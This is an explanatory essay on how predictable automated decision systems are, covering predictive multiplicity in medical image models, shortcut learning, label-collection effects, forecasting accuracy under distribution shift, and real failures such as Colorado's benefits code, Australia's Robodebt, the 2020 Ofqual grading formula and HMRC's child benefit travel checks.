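Even when conditions do not change, equally accurate models can decide the same person's case differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) gives loan approvals and predictions of reoffending as areas where it could lead to arbitrary or discriminatory outcomes.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often similarly accurate medical models disagree. They trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, including X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound. For each combination of image type and network design, they made 50 copies that differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer. In the main comparison, of 1,000 models, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best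 copy in their group. Yet at least two copies disagreed on 1.2% of blood cell images with one network design, and on 50% of breast ultrasounds with another.

The 50% figure needs some care because the ultrasound models had only 546 training images, and an image counted if even one of the 50 copies differed from the rest. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for well-calibrated models, the chance that two copies disagree is roughly their error rate, which would be about 12% here. Even at that rate, many patients' diagnoses would depend on a number that nobody chose for a medical reason.

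A frozen copy of a model gives repeatable results, but the arbitrariness returns when developers retrain or replace it. In the same study, replacing a smaller network with a larger one barely changed average accuracy on X-rays, from 83.0% to 82.8%, but it changed the level of agreement between copies for 13% of the images. A hospital that checked only average accuracy would have missed this change. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers of high-risk systems in the European Union search for other models of comparable accuracy and inform the organisations deploying the systems of cases where the models' predictions conflict.

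### How people label the training cases

Held-out tests can also miss the effects of choices people made before training. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, Science Advances, 2023) examined one such choice, how to ask people for labels. The researchers invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meals policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. They collected 2,000 images or short texts for each.

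One group of people answered factual questions without seeing the rule. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* gives the example of whether a photograph shows a short skirt. If people in this group said yes to any feature that the rule prohibited, the researchers recorded a violation. Another group read the rule and said whether each item broke it. Twenty people labelled every item in each condition.

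The factual method produced more violations than the other method in all four settings, though logically the two should give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what the questions were for, such as judging whether clothes would suit an office, did not remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a decision might harm someone, and see less need to when only describing a picture.

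The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and compared their outputs with the direct judgments. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more violations in every setting. The average loss of accuracy about matched the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For online comments, changing the labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

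The rules were fictional and the labellers were online workers, so the gap may be larger or smaller in a real agency. The comparison also treats direct judgments as correct, and someone who wants rules applied strictly might prefer the harsher model. Either way, the failure is structural rather than a result of chance in training. Models trained on factual labels err in the same direction, and a person who knew how the developers had collected the labels could predict that direction. The developers' own held-out test would not reveal the problem if its labels came from the same factual questions. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend testing such models on direct judgments from the setting where they will be used.

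### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

D'Amour and colleagues ran their experiments in 2020, and many developers now start from a much larger model already trained on a huge, general collection of images or text. This seems to help. The larger photo classifiers in the table disagreed with each other on 6% of ordinary pictures and 25% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 16% and 51% for the smaller ones. But the larger classifiers' accuracy still varied far more on altered images than on ordinary ones.

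Larger models may agree with their copies more often mainly because they are more accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues compared networks with about 5 million and 20 million weights. For retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all the copies agreed rose by 10 and 13 points, respectively. For the other three kinds of image, accuracy and agreement barely changed.

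Results for language models are also mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The larger models' predictions diverged during training and then slowly converged again, while the smaller models' predictions never converged again. Models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which is a concern for decision systems that must handle unusual cases. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that models of the same size can split into two groups depending on the seed, with one group much better at a task than the other. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs, including some outliers, but its largest models have only 410 million weights. Training a leading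 commercial model 50 times would be extremely expensive, so little direct evidence of this kind exists for the largest systems.

Models pretrained on microscope images of tissue provide better evidence on shortcuts. Hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a recognisable signature in the images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 of these models. On their main benchmark, they could identify which hospital a sample came from with 91% to 100% accuracy, using only the model's internal representation of the sample. A classifier built on the model might not use this information, so they also measured how strongly it shaped the representation.

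For each sample, they found the average distance a to the nearest samples of the same tissue class from other hospitals. They also found the average distance b to the nearest samples of a different class from the same hospital. Their score is

(b − a) / (b + a).

A positive score means biology outweighs the hospital's signature, and a negative score means the reverse. The share of samples with a score of zero or below ranged from 9% to 99% across models. In all 20 models, the lowest-scoring tenth of samples had a negative average score.

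The scores also helped predict errors. The researchers trained simple classifiers on top of each model, using data in which hospital and diagnosis increasingly coincided. Models with higher median scores lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three benchmarks. The correlations were lower, at 0.64 to 0.85, for hospitals absent from the training data.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models pretrained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Larger models are not always more robust. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a compact model, trained to imitate a larger one, that coped better than larger models with differences in staining and scanning.

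Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give a reason to expect learned models to behave unpredictably under new conditions. If birds always appear in front of trees in the training photos, a model can label the photos correctly from either the birds or the trees. A few photos of birds in city streets would show that the birds are what matter, but a million more photos of birds in front of trees would not. A larger collection helps to the extent that it happens to include birds in other settings.

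### Narrowing the range

People who are more optimistic about learned models accept much of this but reply that developers can address it, most directly by stress-testing the copy they will deploy. Developers can compare its accuracy across groups of people, try it on data from a different camera or hospital, or change a detail that should not affect the output and check whether it does. Once they have tested a frozen copy on the new camera, it no longer matters much that training with another seed would have given a different result. D'Amour and colleagues stress that test results apply only to the copy tested, so a retrained model needs a new test.

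Stress tests cover only the changes that somebody thought of. A developer who had never considered a switch to a new record system would not have tested how the Boston intensive-care models handled it. In the language experiments, a copy's result on one stress test was usually a poor guide to its result on another.

Developers can also add constraints to training. In the kidney experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. This is expected with underspecification, because F* already contains predictors that do not need the suspect cue. With a structural failure, removing the cue lowers accuracy on data like the training data.

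Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) measured that loss of accuracy for text classifiers in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They planted shortcuts, such as words that usually went with one category, and made them more reliable in one half of the training data than in the other. They then added a penalty for relying on cues whose link to the answer differed between the halves. The penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When they reversed the shortcuts, models trained with the penalty did better than those trained without it in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A complete reversal is a harsh test that favours the method, and an earlier benchmark of naturally occurring shifts found no consistent benefit. The method also needs training data in which the shortcut varies. If every hospital had marked its suspicious moles in the same way, the penalty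 would not have discouraged a model from relying on the marks.

A simple model can still behave unpredictably, although it has fewer ways to go wrong and an expert who can read the weights may notice one that makes no sense. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that people stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population are infected at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second.

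They found a similar problem in linear genetic scores, which add up weighted genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so researchers pick one to represent each cluster. They built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with different representatives. All did about equally well on British participants, but their performance on non-British participants varied much more widely. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, so choosing the score that did best on British participants would have been little help in predicting eye pressure for non-British participants.

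Another option is to run several copies and refer a case to a person unless all the copies agree. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this generally made the remaining predictions more accurate and more consistent, but left some cases undecided. It cannot catch mistakes that all the copies share. Every copy gave the same wrong answer on some of the chest X-rays, so the system would not refer those cases to anyone.

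A similar limit applies to methods that protect particular groups of people. Developers can train a model to do as well as possible for whichever listed group it serves worst. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out that this gives no direct control over how the model treats a group missing from the list. They prove that in some cases the missing group can do worse than under ordinary training. During the Covid-19 pandemic, new variants, vaccination and earlier infection kept changing which groups of patients mattered, and developers who built a model in the first months could not have listed vaccinated patients.

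## The view that following fixed rules is itself the danger

The first two views treat predictability as worth having and disagree about how much of it software provides. People who hold the third view think predictability may be no help at all. A benefits program can produce repeatable results that anyone could foresee and still cut off a family entitled to the money, because its rule does not fit their circumstances. An official who meets the family might notice that something is wrong.

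### Officials who can stop and think

The theory behind this view comes from research on officials. The political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about "street-level bureaucrats", the police officers, teachers, judges and benefits staff who deal with the public directly. He argues that their decisions and routines effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature wrote. For example, if the police never stop drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the limit in practice is higher than the posted one.

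Some of this discretion is unavoidable. Zacka (2018), who did eight months of fieldwork in an American anti-poverty agency, reports that the directives such agencies receive are often vague and conflicting, so front-line staff have to interpret them. *The Automated Administrative State* argues that what justifies agencies' enormous power is their ability to respond expertly to changing conditions. An agency that leaves its decisions to fixed software gives up some of that justification.

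Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, apply Lipsky's idea to software that makes decisions about people. Their main claim is that an official who meets an unfamiliar case can think about what the policy is for and change her understanding of where the line falls before she decides, whereas an algorithm applies a line that was set before the case arrived. The developers can move the line only afterwards, when somebody complains or new training data come in, and sometimes they never do.

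They give the example of Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photos, Facebook made an exception for breastfeeding. Its moderators then had to decide whether the exception covered a baby who was not actually feeding, or an older child, an adult or an animal at the breast. They debated each new kind of picture and worked out a reason before settling on an answer. An image classifier trained on earlier decisions would have sorted the same pictures by their resemblance to old ones.

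More training data would not solve this problem, according to Alkhatib and Bernstein. YouTube's software withheld advertising income from some videos with "transgender" in the title, apparently classifying them as sexual, and restored it when the creators removed the word. People had begun to discuss their gender in public in ways that older videos did not reflect. Rare combinations of circumstances cause a similar problem, since ten times as much data might contain only one more example. Developers can have a person review cases where the software's confidence is low, but its confidence may be high for a case unlike anything in its training data.

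This comparison is rather generous to officials. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that many officials have used their discretion to discriminate, and that some police officers have used it to protect criminals who paid them. They also allow that future software might consider what is new about a case before deciding. They argue that officials can revise a rule in time, but this does not mean that officials usually do so or that their revisions improve the rule.

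### Turning law into code

Even a carefully written rule is unclear in some cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule against taking vehicles into a park, which plainly covers a car but less clearly covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that all general rules have this "open texture", because their writers cannot foresee every combination of facts. A park keeper can wait until a toy car turns up and then ask what the rule is for, but a programmer has to define "vehicle" in advance, and that definition will settle the question even if the programmer never thought about toys.

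Programmers also make mistakes about the clear cases. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, reports that they put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to women with breast or cervical cancer, using income limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another gave food stamps to students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required. The system applied its code as written, and made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions because the code did not match the law.

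Colorado was slow to correct its system's errors, although defenders of algorithms say that a single correction fixes a shared error for everybody. Newspapers reported the cancer rule in 2005, but the state did not fix it until 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's faults.

Testing could have revealed many of these mistakes. Colorado tried the system in a few counties for only 20 days before using it across the state, and the contractor did not test whether the rules in the code matched the policy. In a 2007 audit in Texas, a similar system got four of six test applications for food stamps wrong.

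Caseworkers in both states reviewed the computer's decisions before making them final. Citron thinks this did little good because people tend to trust a computer's answer, even when they suspect it isn't working properly. Caseworkers may also forget the rules if they no longer have to apply them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best-known example of harm from a simple rule. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people.

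The scheme looked for people the government had overpaid in benefits. A computer compared the earnings that recipients had reported with those in their tax records. If the two differed, the agency asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not reply or could not explain the difference, the system took the total that the employer had declared, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. If the average was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment. The government could then take the money from the person's current benefits or tax refund, or send debt collectors, as Self-Employed Australia describes.

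The problem was that entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then leaves her job to study and earns nothing. She claims a student benefit of $500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

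| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $425 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $975 |

The agency paid her $6,500, which was correct, and averaging turns $5,525 of it into a debt.

This is roughly what happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full time for half of the tax year and then claimed a student payment. She later told a royal commission that the mistake in her case was obvious. Her test case in the Federal Court in 2019 led the government to admit the scheme was unlawful. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

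Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but very few benefit recipients do. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data from 2010–11 to 2018–19 for the royal commission. In an article on Austaxpolicy, he reports that among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings in income, and more than 80% of them had periods when their income was more than $200 a fortnight above or below their average.

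So the outcome was foreseeable. The data Whiteford analysed began five years before the scheme. Officials could have taken past recipients whose fortnightly earnings they knew, averaged those earnings, and counted the false debts this produced. Amato's circumstances were not unusual, since Australia's tax year starts in July and its academic year around January.

Robodebt is therefore an imperfect example of a good rule that no longer fits. Whiteford points out that since 1980 governments had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage part-time and casual work, so averaging was unsuitable from the beginning. In 2015 Robodebt changed how the agency used averaging by reducing human investigation of the mismatches, so a crude estimate could become a debt without anybody looking at a payslip.

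### The 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to find another way to grade A-levels, the exams that largely decide who gets into which university. For years it had used statistics on pupils' earlier results to keep national standards steady, but until then each pupil's marks had come from their own exam papers.

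Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. For most classes it then ignored the estimates and used a formula to decide how many of each grade the school should get:

share of pupils getting a grade = C + r(q − p).

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the subject over the previous few years, and r is the proportion of this year's pupils with earlier exam results on record. National statistics are used to predict the share who would get the grade from pupils' earlier results, giving q for this year's pupils and p for the school's previous pupils. If 10% of a school's past pupils got the top grade, q is 12%, p is 9% and r is 1, then 13% of this year's class get it. Those grades go to the pupils their teachers ranked highest, and the remaining grades follow in order down the list.

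The formula could produce reasonable national totals while treating individuals badly. Suppose 4% of a school's past pupils failed history, and this year's class of 25 has similar earlier results. The formula gives one fail to whoever is ranked last, even if everyone in the class would have passed. An outstanding pupil at a school that had never had a top grade could get one only if the whole class had better earlier results than previous classes.

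When Ofqual published the results on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Pupils could see the difference at once, and many lost university places. After four days of protest, the government gave pupils the teacher's estimate wherever it was higher.

Ofqual, the regulator, had tested its formula on pupils from 2019, who had taken real exams. In many subjects the formula gave around four in ten of them the wrong grade, though it was usually off by only one grade. The test was easier than the real task, because Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019 and ranked the pupils by their actual exam marks. Ofqual could foresee roughly how many grades would be wrong, but not which ones.

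Ofqual could also have foreseen that private schools would benefit. Statistics are unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual used teachers' estimates for classes of up to five pupils and gave them some weight in slightly larger ones. Those estimates were generally generous, and private schools have more small classes. The share of top grades rose by almost 5 percentage points at private schools and by about 2 points at state comprehensives.

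Whether the formula failed depends on what it was for. Ministers had asked Ofqual to keep results in line with earlier years, and the formula did that. After the government adopted teachers' estimates instead, about 38% of grades were A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. Using human judgment replaced one kind of unfairness with another, because pupils with cautious teachers got lower grades than equally good pupils with generous ones.

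### The child benefit checks

Many governments now use software to look for benefit fraud. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that such systems have wrongly accused thousands of people worldwide. A recent British scheme is unusually informative because the tax authority, HMRC, ran a pilot and then changed the process. The following account comes mainly from the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

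HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but many do not tell HMRC they have left. In 2024 HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with airline passenger records. The Home Office sent back the names of claimants who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC suspended their payments and asked them to prove they still lived in the UK.

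Both departments knew that the travel data were incomplete. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a person who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have left. A family who flew out and came home by ferry or train could appear never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC not to determine residency from the data alone. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records first and dropped the case if the claimant still seemed to have a job in the UK.

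HMRC began the full scheme in August 2025 without this first check. It had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time, and managers thought the check was too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. The managers moved the check to the end of the process, after HMRC had suspended payments. The matching also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the scheme had started. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

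The National Audit Office compared the results of the two stages, as they stood in April 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Not entitled to the benefit | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Entitled, confirmed by an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed because of payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

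By late July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). Roughly three in five of the families who lost their payments were therefore entitled to them. The scheme also found many real overpayments, and HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million.

Northern Ireland had the worst results. People there can fly out from Belfast, fly back to Dublin and drive home across a border where nobody records the crossing. HMRC investigated 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible.

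HMRC learned of the problem mainly from the people it had affected. Calls from claimants rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September to 13% by the start of October. Members of Parliament complained, and articles in the Guardian and The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, described families who had lost child benefit because of flights they never took (The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* covers the resulting inquiry). HMRC's performance measures counted ineligible claims and money saved, but it had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. Once aware of the problem, it reacted fairly quickly. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, checked payroll records for the open cases, and had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

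HMRC could have foreseen much of this from its own pilot. Even with the payroll check, 1,411 of the 3,656 people whose payments it suspended in the pilot (39%) were eligible. Without the check, it would have suspended payments to another 527 people. If all of them were eligible, 1,938 of the 4,183 suspensions (46%) would have been wrong. At that rate, 23,794 cases would include about 11,000 eligible families.

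The actual number was about 3,400 higher. The five-year period may explain some of the difference, since it could include absences from before the child was born. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision, after the complaints, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. That probably cleared some people who were not entitled, so the true share of wrongful suspensions may be lower than three in five. The pilot results cannot separate these causes, because HMRC changed several things at once and did not test the new version before using it.

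### Who was at fault?

Defenders of algorithms can reply that people caused all of these failures, and that clerks with calculators could have done the same harm by following the same rules. The Australian government chose to average incomes. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that the social services department raised the need for a change in the law in January and February 2015, and that the proposal later put to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging. HMRC staff decided at a workshop to move the payroll check, and no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole.

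The official inquiries largely support this reply. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, only two of which deal directly with automated decision-making. Most of the others concern matters such as legal advice, the duties of public servants and the treatment of claimants. One is that agencies should document the basis for the assumptions behind such schemes. Doing so for Robodebt would have made it harder to overlook how few recipients had stable incomes.

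Officials misapply rules too, and their mistakes can be harder to undo. Australia could cancel all the debts based on averaging because it could identify them. If thousands of caseworkers had each misjudged a few claimants for different reasons, the government would have had to review every file to find the people affected.

This reply answers the charge that algorithms are to blame, but the danger remains. A person who makes a bad rule does far more damage if software can apply it to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone objects. Clerks would have been slower, and some would probably have asked why a student with no job was supposed to have earned $1,000 a fortnight. Predictability helps only if somebody makes the forecast and has the authority to stop the scheme, and it did not protect anyone in these cases. Officials could have worked out the effects of averaging, and Ofqual and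 HMRC had test results that pointed to the trouble, but they went ahead.

Running a rule on known cases would have exposed the false debts in Australia and the wrong decisions in Texas, but it cannot show how the rule will treat a kind of case that nobody has recorded. Alkhatib and Bernstein's argument is strongest for these unrecorded cases. Scores built from old records, such as those courts use before trial, may also be most out of date for them.

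Officials are a safeguard only if they have the time, skill and authority to depart from the rule. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making in the child benefit scheme, and that its staff made each decision to suspend a payment. Those staff still suspended payments to about 14,400 eligible families. Many of these staff were temporary workers following guidance to suspend first and look at the evidence later. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on appeals or human review to catch a bad rule.

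## Can performance on a new population be forecast?

People who hold the three views can agree that a system's score on held-out cases does not show how it will perform on a different population. They disagree about whether anyone can predict that before the system is used. If reliable forecasts exist, an agency can reject a bad system in advance. Otherwise, the agency learns that the system is bad only after it has made mistakes about patients, borrowers or claimants.

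### Straight lines across models

Much of the evidence for regularity comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. For each change of conditions, they trained many models on the same data but varied the design, random seed, number of training pictures and length of training. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new pictures against its accuracy on held-out familiar ones.

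In most of the comparisons, the dots fell close to a straight line. Older theory would have allowed them to be scattered with no clear pattern. It guarantees only that the two accuracies differ by no more than some measure of the distance between the two datasets, which rules out very little when the datasets are far apart.

The fit is best on a transformed scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale has to stop at the top. Miller and colleagues used the probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line is then

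Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

One of the test sets was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by closely following the procedure used for ImageNet, a standard collection. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a = 0.946 and b = −0.309 for this change. A model that classifies about 75% of the ImageNet photographs correctly should therefore classify about 63% of the new ones correctly, and a model that scores 85% on ImageNet should score about 75% on ImageNetV2.

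R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 across 219 models on this test and 0.984 across 162 models that classified satellite images taken several years after their training images. On the smaller photo datasets, old methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as modern neural networks. More training data or longer training moved a model along the line but not off it. These results are evidence against the strong claim that nobody can foresee how learned models respond to new conditions, at least for average accuracy.

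Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why lines appear. Suppose each of two classes forms a round cloud of points, and new conditions shrink the distance between the clouds to 70% of its original value without changing their width. Then a is about 0.7 for every linear model, so 84% accuracy falls to 76%, and 97.7% falls to 92%. The theory assumes the change is unrelated to what the models learned and that the data keep the same pattern of variation. The researchers tested the second assumption by adding noise to photographs. R² was 0.93 when the noise matched the photographs' own pattern of variation and 0.44 when it did not.

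The most worrying exception was a test of models that detect tumours in images of breast tissue from several hospitals. Among models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this spread, although it looks like underspecification. In a test on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, results for models pretrained on ImageNet fell close to one line (R² of 0.88), while results for models trained from scratch were scattered much more widely around a different line (0.54).

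### From a ranking to a forecast

A line across models shows which of them will probably do best in the new place, but it does not by itself show how well any of them will do. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, the dots lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1, but b is 0 at the first hospital and −1 at the second. The models rank in the same order at both, but a model that was 84% accurate in the old place stays at 84% at the first hospital and falls to 50% at the second.

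*Data Curation Matters* (2025) points out that the line can predict accuracy on a new population only if its slope and intercept are known. The direct way to find them is to test several models on new cases with known outcomes, but anyone who has such cases could test the model they intend to use. The same study, which deals with tabular data, warns that accuracy can be a poor measure when one outcome is rare. If 2% of patients have a condition, a model that never raises an alert is 98% accurate.

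Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line using only the new inputs, not their outcomes, by counting how often pairs of models give the same answer. They ran many neural networks on the old and new pictures, recorded how often each pair agreed on each set, and plotted the pairs on the probit scale. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, so it predicts 65% accuracy for the model that should score 63%. Across the datasets where the lines held, the forecasts were off by 2 percentage points or less on average.

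The method also gives some warning of when it is unreliable. On the breast tissue images, accuracy did not follow a line (R² of 0.26), and neither did agreement (0.23). A hospital could check agreement before diagnosing any patients.

This method has two important limits. The slopes matched only for neural networks, while many systems that make decisions about people use logistic regression or decision trees. Agreement also depends only on inputs, so if a new hospital's patients have the same recorded inputs as the old hospital's but different outcomes, every pair of models will agree exactly as often as before. The agreement line will then look perfect and forecast no drop in performance, however large the real drop is.

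### Decisions about people

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, ran the test closest to the decisions that agencies, hospitals and lenders make. Their benchmark has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks using tabular data about people or institutions. For each task, they trained models on some groups and tested them on a group left out of training. They compared 19 methods, including decision trees, neural networks and techniques designed for distribution shift. The table shows the change in accuracy for a well-tuned tree model on eight of the tasks.

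| Prediction | What differed in the new group | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |
| Household received food stamps | Region | −2.4 |
| Diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.1 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability | −14.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Outside estimate of risk | −22.6 |
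| Pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |

Across all tasks and methods, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.81. This result is weaker than it may appear because it pools different tasks, some of which are probably easier than others in both groups. Old accuracy alone also accounts for only about two thirds of the variation in new accuracy. An agency that knew only the correlation could not tell whether accuracy would drop by 1 point or by 34.

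The four tasks with the largest drops in accuracy were also the four in which the frequency of the outcome changed most. Gardner and colleagues found that old accuracy and the size of that change together accounted for more than 99% of the variation in new accuracy.

The frequency of an outcome can matter this much when a model is more accurate for one outcome than another. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of borrowers who repay and 50% of those who default. It is right 86% of the time if 20% of borrowers default, but only 68% of the time if 60% do.

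This suggests that a lender with a good estimate of the new default rate could forecast much of the drop. But the 99% figure probably overstates how accurate such forecasts would be, because it measures how well a formula fits the 15 tasks used to produce it, which is easier than predicting the result on a new one. The researchers also included only tasks where a strong model's accuracy changed significantly, so the benchmark cannot be used to estimate how often moving to a new population does no harm.

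None of the techniques for coping with shift eliminated the drops in accuracy. Several made them smaller, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the old group rather than raising it on the new one, so a small drop is a poor reason to choose a model.

### Misleading correlations

Researchers have proposed many other ways to forecast performance from unlabelled data. Some use the model's confidence. If the model is right about 80% of old cases, for example, these methods find the confidence level that it exceeds on 80% of them. The share of new cases above that level is the forecast accuracy. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten forecasting methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured the rank correlation between forecast and actual performance, which is 1 if a method puts the models in exactly the right order and negative if it tends to reverse them. They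 called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

| New data | Agreement method | Confidence method | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially degraded photos | 0.99 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Later satellite images | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Breast tissue from a new hospital | −0.64 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Photos of blond men | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | −0.53 | 0.05 | 1 |

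The methods do best on artificial damage, which most earlier tests also used. They do worst on groups of people who do not fit a correlation the model has learned. In the photographs of faces, most blond people in the training data were women and most men had dark hair. Models learned to treat sex as a clue to hair colour, so they confidently classified blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence will count these mistakes as correct answers. Checking whether two models agree does not help much either, because models that use the same misleading clue will make the same mistake.

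Another possible explanation is that everyone in this test group had the same correct label. Yu and colleagues checked this on a different dataset by forecasting accuracy for one category of picture at a time. Five methods that do not need a mixture of labels still worked fairly well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This suggests that the misleading correlation was the main cause, although it is only one check on one dataset.

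An average can hide the same problem even when outcomes are available. In their work on planted shortcuts, Grunenwald and colleagues report that one text classifier scored 76% without the planted cue, 87% when the cue pointed to the right answer and 57% when it pointed to the wrong one, for an average of 73%. A version trained with their penalty for unstable cues averaged only 70% but scored at least 67% in every condition. Someone who forecast the average correctly would still not know how accurate the classifier would be for the people for whom the cue was wrong.

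### Guarantees under new conditions

Some systems decide only the cases they are confident about and pass the rest to a person. The operator can then aim to guarantee, for example, that at least 90% of the system's own decisions are right. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many labelled cases this takes. If the true error rate is 5%, the operator needs 179 decided cases to have an 80% chance of passing the statistical test. Separate guarantees for 50 groups of people require 450 cases per group. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the permitted 10%, the number rises to 13,407 per group.

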